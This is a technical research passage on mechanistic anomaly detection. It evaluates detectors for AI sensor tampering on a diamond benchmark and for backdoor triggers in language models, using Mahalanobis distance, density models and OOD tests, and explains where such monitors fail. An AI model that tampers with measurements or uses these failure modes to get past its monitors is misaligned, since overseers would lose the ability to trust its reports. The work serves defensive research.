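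The paper used a probe trained with the true labels as a ceiling, but it is inconsistent about how close the other techniques came. According to the results section, no technique comes close to the ceiling on the diamonds task, but according to the summary table and the discussion, the techniques nearly match it.

A detector that perfectly recognises anything unlike the trusted set, but can't tell harmless novelty from tampering, would reach the 0.91 AUROC if 82% of the real positives looked familiar. It would rank the familiar ones correctly and guess on the others, so if a share n of the real positives is new, its AUROC is 1 − n/2.

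That seems unlikely if "familiar" means built from familiar actions. Each program contains four to nine actions, and about two-thirds of the action templates available for untrusted programs never appear in trusted ones. So the probe was probably doing more than noticing new actions. Results were similar on programs built from actions that the researchers had kept out of training, which is encouraging.

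However, the test left out some of the hardest harmless cases. The researchers excluded programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one sensor would have read positive even without it, as if somebody had pasted a photograph over a camera. They reasoned that detecting diamonds and detecting tampering could each remove the incentive to tamper, so it would be acceptable for a detector to classify these programs either way. Such programs made up half of the data they generated, and in them a safe diamond looks most like tampering.

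An AUROC of 0.93 would also leave many false alarms. Roger and colleagues showed how to choose a threshold without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores. They aimed to miss 5% of the fakes, and the tampering probe missed 3.8%. If the real and fake scores followed bell curves of equal width, that threshold would flag about 38% of the real positives. With the proportions in the training data, it would catch about 1,900 fakes and raise about 3,000 false alarms.

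The other datasets were harder. On the generated stories, the tampering probe did best, followed by the dirtiness and concept-erasure probes, but all scored far below the ceiling, which was almost perfect. Probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes as more genuine than real successes. On text properties, the tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines but fell short of the ceiling. On function correctness, the baselines beat the new techniques, and even the probe trained on the true labels did poorly.

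This pattern fits the idea of half-finished tampering reasonably well. Mixed readings are strong evidence of tampering in the diamond and story datasets. In the function dataset, they usually occur because a program has an ordinary bug and fails some of its tests, so a probe trained on them may learn to recognise ordinary bugs instead of tampering. But the function model also had trouble predicting the test results, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests, and Roger and colleagues couldn't say whether the techniques or the datasets were responsible.

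The successful methods may not have worked for the intended reasons. Exclusion fine-tuning was meant to exploit a shared internal cause of the sensor readings, but a version with half of the procedure removed did just as well, at 0.90. Replacing Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters hardly changed the diamond results. The researchers took this as a hint that the models mostly relied on patterns in the data unrelated to their existing knowledge of code.

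The benchmark also used fixed data, in which the researchers had created the tampering themselves. Training an AI system to avoid the detector would discourage botched tampering attempts, which the tampering probe needs to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could supply examples by staging partial tampering, which should be easier than fooling every sensor at once, or by training a copy of the system to tamper where it can do less harm.

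## Which kinds of distribution shift change a model's mechanism?

In the diamond data, the diamond was always safe when the sensors were positive in the trusted set, but only 80% of the time in the untrusted set. Statisticians call this change a concept shift, one of four common kinds of distribution shift. The four kinds differ in how much evidence they leave inside a network.

### Four kinds of shift

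Let x be an input and y its correct answer. Their joint distribution can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given input, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs with a given answer. Suppose a hospital has a network that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "healthy".

- In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The hospital buys a new scanner that makes brighter images.
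- In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes. The hospital starts counting faint shadows as pneumonia, so the same image has a new correct answer.
- In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but each case looks the same as before.
- In a semantic shift, new values of y appear. A patient arrives with a lung disease that fits neither label.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate and semantic shift in this way, following the dataset-shift literature. The survey by Yang and colleagues also calls semantic shift "label shift".

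The kinds of shift also overlap. Suppose 1% of patients have pneumonia, and a certain shadow appears in 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients. A patient with the shadow then has an 8% chance of having pneumonia. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the chance rises to 50%, so this label shift has also changed p(y | x). A network that learned the 8% figure will still output it after the shift, which is badly wrong, even though nothing about its processing is unusual.

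### A fixed network can only respond to its input

A network's weights normally stay the same after deployment, which limits what a detector inside it can find.

1. The same input always produces the same activations and the same output, by the same mechanism. (If the system has a memory or makes random choices, these count as part of the input.)
2. A shift can therefore bring a new mechanism into use only by changing which inputs arrive.
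3. In a pure concept shift, p(x) stays the same, so the activations and anomaly scores have the same distributions as before.
4. Any detector that uses only the network and its inputs will then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at telling new inputs from old ones.

If the hospital changes its criteria and 5% of scans now have a different correct answer, the network will keep giving the old answers. Someone has to compare its answers with new diagnoses to discover the problem, because examining its activations would not reveal it.

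This changes if the input contains evidence of the cause. Suppose each scan has a date printed on it, and the new criteria apply from a certain day. Because the date is part of x, the correct answer for each x stays the same, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift towards later dates. A network trained on both sets of criteria might have a separate rule for later scans. If the trusted set contains only earlier scans, a detector could flag the first use of that rule.

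Each kind of shift can therefore leave the network using only mechanisms it used on the trusted set, or cause it to use a new one.

| Shift | Familiar mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | A scan is brighter, but the network responds to the same shadow. | A scan has a printed marker that the network learned to associate with pneumonia, and no trusted scan has one. |
| Concept | The criteria change, but the scans do not. | The criteria change with the printed date, and the network has a separate rule for later dates. |
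| Label | Pneumonia becomes more common, but the cases are of familiar types. | A rare form of pneumonia, absent from the trusted set, becomes common, and the network has a separate rule for it. |
| Semantic | A new disease casts a similar shadow, and the network calls it pneumonia for the usual reason. | A new disease activates a unit that was silent on every trusted scan, and the unit changes the answer. |

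In the label-shift case in the right-hand column, a form of pneumonia that is rare enough will probably be missing from the trusted set, even though it was part of the original distribution. The detector then has no examples of how the network handles it.

### Tampering as a concept shift

Whether tampering is detectable also depends on the network's inputs. A successful fake can't be detected from the sensor readings alone, as in the vault example.

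In the diamond benchmark, the model's input x is the full text of a program that determines both the readings and what happens to the diamond. Each program either keeps the diamond or loses it, so p(y | x) is the same in the trusted and untrusted sets. Tampering is therefore a covariate shift towards programs that fake the readings.

That makes detection possible, but only if the network also represents the tampering in some form. The network might have learned that a certain instruction makes the shine check positive without representing whether the diamond is still there. A detector inside the network could then flag the instruction as unfamiliar, but it would have no way to distinguish a fake from a harmless novelty.

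The hospital could face a version of this problem that no internal detector can solve. If somebody replaces a sick patient's scan with a healthy person's, the network correctly processes it as an ordinary healthy scan. The scan alone contains no evidence of the swap, although a network that also received the patient's records might detect a mismatch in age or build.

### Full-spectrum OOD detection

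Most OOD tests measure how well a detector separates familiar classes from new ones, using familiar images that look much like the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposes a harder test, in which the detector must flag new classes but accept images of familiar classes that look different from the training data, such as a blurry photo of a dog.

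They showed why this matters with a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One of their scores used only the average and spread of the activations in each channel of the network's first layer, which mostly reflect an image's style, such as its contrast and texture. This score separated the digits from notMNIST, a set of printed letters, with an AUROC of 0.998. A detector could therefore get a nearly perfect result on the standard test without recognising digits.

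They then added digits from two other collections, including photographs of house numbers, to the images the detector should accept. Detection performance on the same letters fell from 0.888 to 0.325 for a common score, the classifier's highest label probability. The score now usually ranked a letter as more normal than a digit.

Their remedy was to subtract the style. If x_n stands for the first-layer statistics and x for the features near the output, their score is

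log p(x) − log p(x_n)

with higher values for more familiar images. A change of style that makes both probabilities ten times smaller cancels out. The score reached 0.967 on the letters in the full-spectrum test. But style can also be useful evidence. On the standard test with pictures of textures, which look nothing like digits, the new score managed only 0.773, while the highest label probability reached 0.993.

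### How much do detectors lose?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the full-spectrum test at a larger scale in *OpenOOD v1.5*, using classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The detector had to accept three extra sets of images of familiar objects: corrupted photographs (with noise or blur, for example), artistic renditions such as sketches and cartoons, and new photographs gathered separately. This lowered most detectors' AUROC by more than 0.10 on new classes similar to the familiar ones.

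Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, used the same three extra collections with newer networks and detectors. One network was DINOv2, which learned its features from unlabeled images. All ten detectors they tested on it lost between 0.10 and 0.27.

| Network | Detector | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
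| ResNet-50 | Highest label probability | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| ResNet-50 | MOS, which sorts classes into groups | 0.729 | 0.662 |
| DINOv2 | Energy, which combines the raw scores for all classes | 0.806 | 0.665 |
| DINOv2 | OODD, which collects unfamiliar examples during testing | 0.870 | 0.740 |
| DINOv2 | OCO, which checks whether the objects in an image usually occur together | 0.878 | 0.774 |

The ResNet-50 rows come from Zhang and colleagues and cover only new classes that are similar to the familiar ones. The DINOv2 rows come from Dai and colleagues, who developed OCO, and are averages over five collections of new classes, which include both similar and very different ones. On the hardest of the five, eight of the ten detectors scored below 0.5 in the full-spectrum test.

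The pooled figures understate the problem. The ResNet-50 test had about 50,000 altered images and 45,000 ordinary ones. An AUROC on pooled images is the weighted average of the AUROCs on each part, so an overall score of 0.608 with 0.760 on the ordinary images implies about 0.47 on the altered ones. So the highest label probability was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing altered familiar objects from new classes.

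Newer networks have raised scores on the standard test. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports an average score of 0.894 over the same five collections, using ConvNeXt V2's highest label probability as the detector. However, ConvNeXt V2's developers first trained it on ImageNet-21K, the source of one of the five test sets, so some of the "new" classes may have been in its training data.

Covariate shift also causes errors in detectors built on other kinds of model. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that detectors based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had AUROCs more than 20% lower when the familiar images were corrupted. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) found that detectors for satellite and aerial images often reject familiar classes after a covariate shift.

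Training on varied images improves detection somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on artificially distorted photographs, one detector's full-spectrum AUROC on new classes similar to the training classes rose from 0.612 to 0.697.

A detector may also fail because its reference data are out of date, even though the activations still contain the information it needs. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrupted images from both the familiar and the new classes, much as bad weather affects everything a car's camera records. The AUROC of detectors that relied on training statistics fell to around 0.5. But when they used the true labels to draw a line between the average activations of the two groups, an image's position along that line still separated the groups well. The line moved as the corruption changed.

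Their own detector estimates the line from unlabelled test images as they arrive. On corrupted ImageNet images, it beat the earlier detectors by at least 0.09. Each batch in the main tests was half familiar and half new, which makes the two groups easier to find than if new classes were rare.

### Should a detector accept altered images?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to accept blurry images. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. Second, if a flag stops the classifier from answering, false alarms on blurry images waste its ability to classify them.

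*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a detector should flag altered images because they can make a network's output unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also treats ImageNet's corrupted photographs and artistic renditions as anomalies to detect. A detector that improves on tests that label such images anomalous may well get worse on tests that label them normal.

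The classifiers' own mistakes are a good reason to flag the altered images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% on the ordinary images to 54% on the ordinary and altered images combined, which implies about 35% on the altered images alone. The classifier often fails on images that a person can still recognise, such as a cartoon of a dog.

I think the disagreement is mostly about what the detector is for. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate properties, each useful to detect for its own reason. One detector might flag a bicycle as outside the known categories, while another might flag that it is night and the system may perform worse.

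MAD needs a different rule from either. A backdoor trigger, such as a checkerboard in the corner of a frog image, is a covariate shift that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Yang and colleagues also list adversarial examples as covariate shift. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of these images, including those that are most important for MAD to catch. Subtracting the style could even make them harder to detect, because a trigger that mainly affects the first-layer statistics would make the image look more familiar.

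A MAD detector should ignore a label shift among familiar cases, a brighter scan that the network reads in the usual way, and arguably a new disease that the network misclassifies as pneumonia for the usual reason. The detector should flag a familiar object if the network used a different rule than usual to label it.

It is harder to tell whether artistic renditions change a model's mechanism. When a network mislabels a cartoon dog, it may have applied its usual process to a picture that lacks the fur texture it relies on, or it may have relied on something it never used for photographs. The wrong label alone doesn't show which happened. A designer could make the detector accept cartoons by adding them to the trusted set, but the detector would then also accept whatever process the network uses on the cartoons it mislabels.

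## How well does Mahalanobis distance serve as a mechanism-level baseline?

The simplest way to turn a trusted set into a detector is to record the model's activations on it and measure how far each new activation is from the average. Johnston et al. and Keenan et al. both measured this with Mahalanobis distance, as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

### From trusted activations to a score

Let h be the list of k activations that a network computes at one layer. The designer runs the network on the trusted inputs and computes the mean activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every unit and the covariance of every pair of units. If the trusted activations follow a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in k dimensions), the log density of a new activation is

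log p(h) = −½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) + constant

Only the first term depends on h. Ranking inputs by how improbable their activations are is therefore the same as ranking them by the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose two units each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80, because the units normally rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, grows fastest in the directions in which normal data vary least, as *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) notes.

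If the data are Gaussian with known mean and covariance, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) uses this standard result to find outliers. For a layer of 512 units, d² would average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and 5% of normal inputs would exceed about 566. Real activations are rarely Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold using trusted inputs held out from the fit.

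Mahalanobis distance can obscure a clear signal in one direction because it also includes the normal variation in all the others. Suppose an anomaly shifts the activations by five standard deviations in just one of 512 directions. A detector using only that direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. The shift adds an average of 25 to the full squared distance, which already has a standard deviation of 32, so the AUROC falls to about 0.7.

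### Layers, tokens and small samples

The designer first has to choose which layer's activations to use. A layer before the model has recognised a trigger can't show the effect of recognising it. Near the output, two mechanisms that lead to the same answer may produce similar activations. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) found that earlier layers of image classifiers often gave better scores than the final features.

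A language model also computes separate activations for every token (a word or part of a word). The final prompt token's activations are a natural choice for computing the distance, because they can depend on the whole prompt. Averaging over all tokens would dilute the effect of a trigger that affects only a few. Lee and colleagues averaged each channel over the whole image, which would similarly dilute the effect of a small checkerboard in one corner.

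Using several layers avoids having to pick one, but the designer must then decide how to weight them. Lee and colleagues learned the weights from 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images. When they tuned the detector on adversarial examples instead, its AUROC on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.984 to 0.844 for one classifier. A MAD designer has no labelled anomalies of the right kind, so results with learned weights overstate what the distance can do for MAD. Keenan and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian at each of eight layers and combined the scores.

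A different problem is that Σ has no inverse when the sample is too small. With 1,000 trusted inputs and 4,096 units, the sample has no variance in at least 3,097 directions. The two common remedies treat those directions in opposite ways.

- The pseudo-inverse, which *Igeood* (2022) describes as the usual substitute, ignores them.
- Shrinkage replaces Σ with (1 − α)Σ + αvI, where v is the average variance of the units and I is the identity matrix. Every direction then has some variance, and a departure in an unused direction raises the score. Keenan and colleagues set the shrinkage to 0.05, with 4,409 samples to fit.

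The choice between the pseudo-inverse and shrinkage matters for the 20-bit network, whose hidden unit is inactive throughout any trusted sample that lacks the secret string. If the activations are the 20 bits and the hidden unit, the pseudo-inverse gives a d² of about 20 for every string, including the secret one. With a shrinkage of 0.05, d² is about 104 for the secret string and still about 20 for all the others.

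Johnston and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the top principal components, the directions in which the trusted activations vary most. It would miss the silent unit too. But shrinkage can raise false alarms if the trusted set is small, because other normal inputs use many of the directions that seem unused in that set.

### One mean for each class

A single Gaussian fits badly if the trusted activations form several clusters. Suppose one class has activations around −10 and another around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new activation of 0 equals the overall mean, so its d² is 0, the lowest possible score, even though no trusted activation is near it.

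Lee and colleagues gave each class c its own mean μ_c, kept one covariance matrix for all of them, and scored an input by its distance from the nearest class:

score = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The activation of 0 now scores 100. One test used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The highest label probability had an AUROC of 0.899, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.939 using only the final features. Adding weighted scores from other layers and slightly adjusting each image before scoring raised this to 0.991.

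The class means mattered less than the argument for them suggests. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, used a single Gaussian in the same test and also got an AUROC of 0.939. They then divided the 512 directions by how much the training data varied along them. The nine with the most variance gave an AUROC of 0.881, and the remaining 503 gave 0.941. But a simple classifier was right 94.1% of the time using the top nine directions and 20.5% of the time using the others.

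Most of the evidence that an image was unfamiliar came from activation directions with little bearing on its label. This is useful for OOD detection but a problem for MAD, because a high score may mean that the input was unusual in parts of the activations that the model hardly used to choose its output.

### Subtracting what all the classes share

By contrast, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found the useful signal in the 120 directions with the most variance. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which looks similar. The two sets differed in those 120 directions, but the other directions added about the same amount to every image's score and obscured the difference.

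The house numbers looked very different from the training photographs, which probably explains the contrast. A MAD designer doesn't know which case applies, so they can't safely discard either group of directions.

The correction by Ren and colleagues is the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class, and subtract its distance d₀² from the distance to each class:

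relative d²_c = d²_c − d₀²

This amounts to comparing how likely an activation is for its class with how likely it is for the data as a whole. On the CIFAR-100 test, AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.810. For models pre-trained on large datasets, the gain depended on whether the researchers had fine-tuned the model for the task.

| Model and test | Plain, before fine-tuning | Relative, before | Plain, after fine-tuning | Relative, after |
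|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, requests of an unfamiliar kind | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| BERT, genomic sequences | 0.485 | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.720 |

Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of the features that the familiar and unfamiliar inputs share, which would leave less to subtract.

The subtraction can remove evidence useful for MAD. In a direction where every class has the same mean, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian have the same variance, so the two distances cancel however far the new activation lies from that mean. A unit that responds only to a trigger is inactive for every trusted class, so it would add little or nothing to the score. The relative distance also requires dividing the trusted set into groups, because with only one group it is always zero. Johnston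 and colleagues tried a simplified relative distance in early tests on their language models and dropped it because it did worse than the plain distance.

### Removing the length of the activations

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigates why the class-conditional distance works well for some ImageNet classifiers and badly for others of similar accuracy. If feature vectors were Gaussian with a shared covariance, their length (Euclidean norm) would vary little. In the classifiers where the distance worked badly, the length varied a lot, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not they were familiar, so a plain black image could pass as normal.

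Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians and before scoring. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 classifiers. Detection got worse for only three classifiers, two of which already had well-behaved feature lengths. In tests by Keenan and colleagues on backdoored language models, normalizing always helped, but the AUROC for the software-engineer trigger was still only 0.581.

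Normalising also prevents one false alarm. When the adding network's input is ten times the usual size, its activations keep their proportions, so the normalised score doesn't change. For the same reason, the detector would miss an unusual mechanism that changed only the size of the activations.

### A broken rule at the usual distance

Suppose a model answers questions about whether statements are true, and three of its units matter:

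- h₁ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false.
- h₂ is 1 if the question is "Is this true?" and −1 if it is "Is this false?"
- h₃ is 1 if the model is about to answer "yes" and −1 if it is about to answer "no".

The right answer is always h₃ = h₁h₂. Let h₁ and h₂ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1 on the trusted set, where the model always answers correctly. Each unit then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of h₁ and h₃ is the average of h₁ × h₁h₂, which is the average of h₂, or 0. The other covariances are also 0, so Σ is the identity matrix and

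d² = h₁² + h₂² + h₃² = 3

for every trusted input. If something makes the model give the wrong answer every time, then h₃ = −h₁h₂ and d² is still 3. The AUROC is 0.5, however much trusted data the designer collects, even though two of the three units are enough to predict the third exactly.

None of the variants helps. Every activation vector has the same length, so normalising changes nothing. Grouping the trusted inputs by answer also fails. h₁ and h₂ are always equal when the answer is "yes" and opposite when it is "no", and a covariance matrix shared between the groups averages these two relations to zero. The relative distance also fails. A separate covariance matrix for each answer would catch the anomaly, but estimating one for every group takes far more data.

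*Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a similar example, a point on a sphere that differs from every reference point but is no further from the mean than they are. In the three-unit case, the designer could add the product h₁h₂ as a feature, and the covariance would then capture the rule. With 1,000 units, there are 499,500 such products, and the rule might involve three units or more.

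### Comparing one layer with the next

The distance can do more to test how activations are related if the designer applies it to two layers jointly. Let a be the activations of an earlier layer and b those of a later one. From the trusted set, the designer fits the best linear prediction of b from a,

b̂ = μ_b + Σ_ba Σ_aa⁻¹ (a − μ_a)

where Σ_aa is the covariance of a and Σ_ba holds the covariances between the two layers. The residual r = b − b̂ is the part of the later layer that the prediction misses, and its covariance is S = Σ_bb − Σ_ba Σ_aa⁻¹ Σ_ab.

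On the trusted set, r has no correlation with a. Replacing the pair (a, b) with (a, r) is an invertible linear change, which leaves Mahalanobis distance as it was. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, their distances simply add up:

d²(a, b) = d²(a) + rᵀ S⁻¹ r

If the two units with a correlation of 0.9 are in different layers, the prediction is b̂ = 0.9a and S is 0.19. For the point (2, −2), the first term is 4, the residual is −3.8 and the second term is 76, which gives the earlier total of 80. For (2, 2), the second term is only 0.2. A detector that scored each layer separately and added the results would give both points a score of 8.

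The designer can also drop the first term and use only the residual, so that a strange input no longer raises the score just by being strange. Suppose b = a on all trusted inputs, where a is never far from 0. An input with a = 10 is far from normal, but if b is also 10, the residual is zero. If the network has a unit that responds only when a exceeds 5, and b comes out as 15, the residual is 5. (When the relation is exact on the trusted set, S is zero and needs a small amount of shrinkage.)

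### What the residual can reveal in a fixed network

If a includes everything the network passes on at that point, b is always a fixed function of it, b = F(a). A backdoor can't break this relation, because the backdoor is part of F. So the residual measures only how far F(a) is from the linear approximation fitted to the trusted data.

That can still be informative. If the later layer responds to a trigger unit that was silent on the trusted set, the fit had no data from which to learn the unit's effect, so the effect appears in the residual. But there are several things the residual can't do:

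- It can't show an anomaly that was complete before the earlier layer. If the network already represents a frog as an airplane at a, everything after that may be ordinary.
- It can't distinguish a new mechanism from an ordinary nonlinear one that the trusted inputs never pushed far enough to show.
- It can't show whether the unexpected part of b affected the output.

A linear prediction also fails on the three-unit rule. The best linear guess of h₃ from h₁ and h₂ is always 0, so the residual has the same size whether the answer is right or wrong. A more flexible predictor could learn the product from the trusted set. It would predict the right answer even when the model was about to give the wrong one, so the residual would be 2 or −2 instead of 0.

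A more flexible predictor can be worse at detecting anomalies. If it reproduced F perfectly, as a copy of the network's own layers would, its residual would be zero on every input, including the anomalies. The method works only if the predictor learns the usual rule without the exception. Fitting it only to trusted data makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### When is the plain distance a fair baseline?

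The plain Mahalanobis distance is a reasonable baseline when anomalies move the average activation or use directions that trusted inputs barely use. Johnston and colleagues checked the first condition on their language models by dividing the squared distance between the average normal and average anomalous activations by the total variance. None of the detectors did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Computing the ratio requires labelled anomalies, so a designer can use it to explain a result but not to predict whether the detector will work.

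Mahalanobis distance also takes little compute. Keenan and colleagues report that activation-based baselines take about 0.1 seconds per input on a small language model, compared with about 12 seconds for their own method. A detector that uses more compute should at least outperform Mahalanobis distance at detection.

A fair comparison gives both detectors the same trusted data, as the tests by Keenan and colleagues did. Researchers should use enough shrinkage that unused directions still count towards the distance, and should also try normalised activations. They should fix the layer, or the rule for combining layers, before looking at any anomalies. Reporting only the layer with the highest AUROC makes the distance look better than it would be in use, because nobody could pick that layer without the labels.

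The test cases matter as much as the settings. They should include strange inputs that the model handles in its usual way, and familiar activations in forbidden combinations, like the wrong answers in the three-unit example.

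## Would a perfect density model of activations catch every unusual mechanism?

In the three-unit example, Mahalanobis distance couldn't separate wrong answers from right ones, but an exact density model would give every wrong answer a probability of zero. This suggests a general argument for richer models. The activations of all the layers record every step between the input and the output. If the network uses a new process, some activation or combination of activations must differ from those on the trusted set. A detector that learned the trusted distribution exactly should therefore catch the new process, however subtle the difference.

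The weak point is the last step. Activations can differ from all the trusted ones without having a low density.

### Normalizing flows and diffusion models

Two kinds of neural network can learn much more complicated distributions than a Gaussian. A normalizing flow is an invertible network g that turns an activation vector h into a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts g until z follows a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of h is then

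log p(h) = log p_z(g(h)) + log |det ∂g/∂h|

where the determinant measures how much g expands the space around h. Because g can bend and stretch space, a flow can fit curved shapes and separate clusters.

To build a diffusion model of activations, the designer mixes random noise into real activations and trains a network to remove it. Applying the network repeatedly, starting from pure noise, produces new activations that resemble real ones.

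Real flows and diffusion models are imperfect, but more data or computing power can improve them. Suppose the designer has the exact density, so that any remaining failures are ones better training could never fix.

### Later layers add nothing to a perfect model

In a network with fixed weights, each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's. Suppose the inputs are discrete, like text, and call the activations of the successive layers a₁, a₂, …, a_L. Their joint probability is

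p(a₁, …, a_L) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(a_L | a_{L−1})

Each layer determines the next, so every factor after the first in the joint probability of the activations equals 1. A perfect model of all the activations therefore gives an input the same score as a perfect model of the first layer. If the first layer keeps different inputs distinct, that score is the probability of the input, and the model works as an OOD detector.

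A density model of only some activations can do better than a perfect model of all of them. In the 20-bit network, a perfect model of all the activations does no better than chance, but a model of just the string's first bit and the hidden unit that recognises the secret string has an AUROC of 1.0. The unit is 1 for the secret string and 0 for every other string, so the pair of values has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ for the secret string and about 1/2 for any other.

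The improvement comes from keeping the unit that the weights supply and discarding the other 19 bits, which made every string look equally rare.

### Density depends on the coordinates

With continuous activations there is a further problem. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a transformation stretches or squeezes the space. If f is an invertible map, then

p_new(f(h)) = p(h) / |det ∂f/∂h|

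Suppose a unit's activation h lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2h on the trusted set. The table shows how the density at two points changes if the designer records h² or h⁴ instead of h. All three carry the same information.

| Recorded value | Density where h = 0.1 | Density where h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| h² | 1 | 1 |
| h⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low density would flag the first point when using h, the second when using h⁴, and neither when using h². Linear rescaling doesn't change which points have the lowest density, because it divides every density by the same number, but neural networks are not linear.

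Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that a change of coordinates can make almost any distribution uniform, so that a perfect density model gives every point the same score. Their construction replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. They also showed that stretching a single coordinate can produce any ranking of the points by density.

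Le Lan and Dinh proved that fixing the distribution in advance, as a flow does when it maps everything to a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem either. With two or more dimensions, there is always an invertible map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly.

Training shapes a network's activations to suit its task, so distances and volumes in activation space may be meaningful. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector. They object that using density on whatever representation is available assumes that the representation suits the task, and that few people state or defend this assumption. Good features don't guarantee that the assumption holds, because Le Lan and Dinh's argument still works for a representation that contains only task-relevant information.

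In MAD, different layers may represent the same information in different coordinates. Perfect density models of two such layers can therefore rank the same inputs differently.

### Rare inputs that use the usual mechanism

Even with agreed coordinates, low density is evidence that an input is rare, and an input can be rare without using a new mechanism. Text is a clean example because relabeling discrete inputs doesn't change their probabilities.

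Suppose each token in an ordinary prompt has a probability of about 1/10 given the tokens before it. A 20-token prompt then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a 100-token prompt 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a backdoor trigger with a probability of one in a million replaces one token of the short prompt, the prompt's probability falls to 10⁻²⁵, which is still 10⁷⁵ times that of the harmless long prompt.

Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens corrects for length, and the triggered prompt then looks stranger than an ordinary one. But a prompt on an obscure subject, with an average probability of 1/20 per token, looks stranger still, even if the model answers it in the usual way.

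A rare case can also have a high density. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. The white pixels look anomalous to a person, but a perfect density model flags only the dark grey ones. The white pixels have the same density as the near-black ones because their colours occupy a thousandth of the volume. A backdoor that always puts activations in the same small region could be just as hard to find if the trusted set contained a few triggered inputs.

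Finally, density counts every feature, whether or not the output depends on it. Let u be the features that determine the output and r all the others. Then

log p(u, r) = log p(u) + log p(r | u)

and ordinary variation in the second term can hide a large drop in the first. This is why Mahalanobis distance did poorly on a shift in one of 512 directions. If the activations are Gaussian, the squared distance is already a perfect density score, so a richer model could not improve on it.

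### Image models that preferred unfamiliar images

Researchers first met these difficulties in practice with image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on one set of images and measured the density it assigned to another. They reported bits per dimension, the negative log density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means higher density.

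| Training images | New images from the same collection | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

In both cases Glow gave the unfamiliar images the higher density. Over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the log density of house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd pictures did not cause the difference. The same thing happened with two other kinds of density model, and averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour got the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

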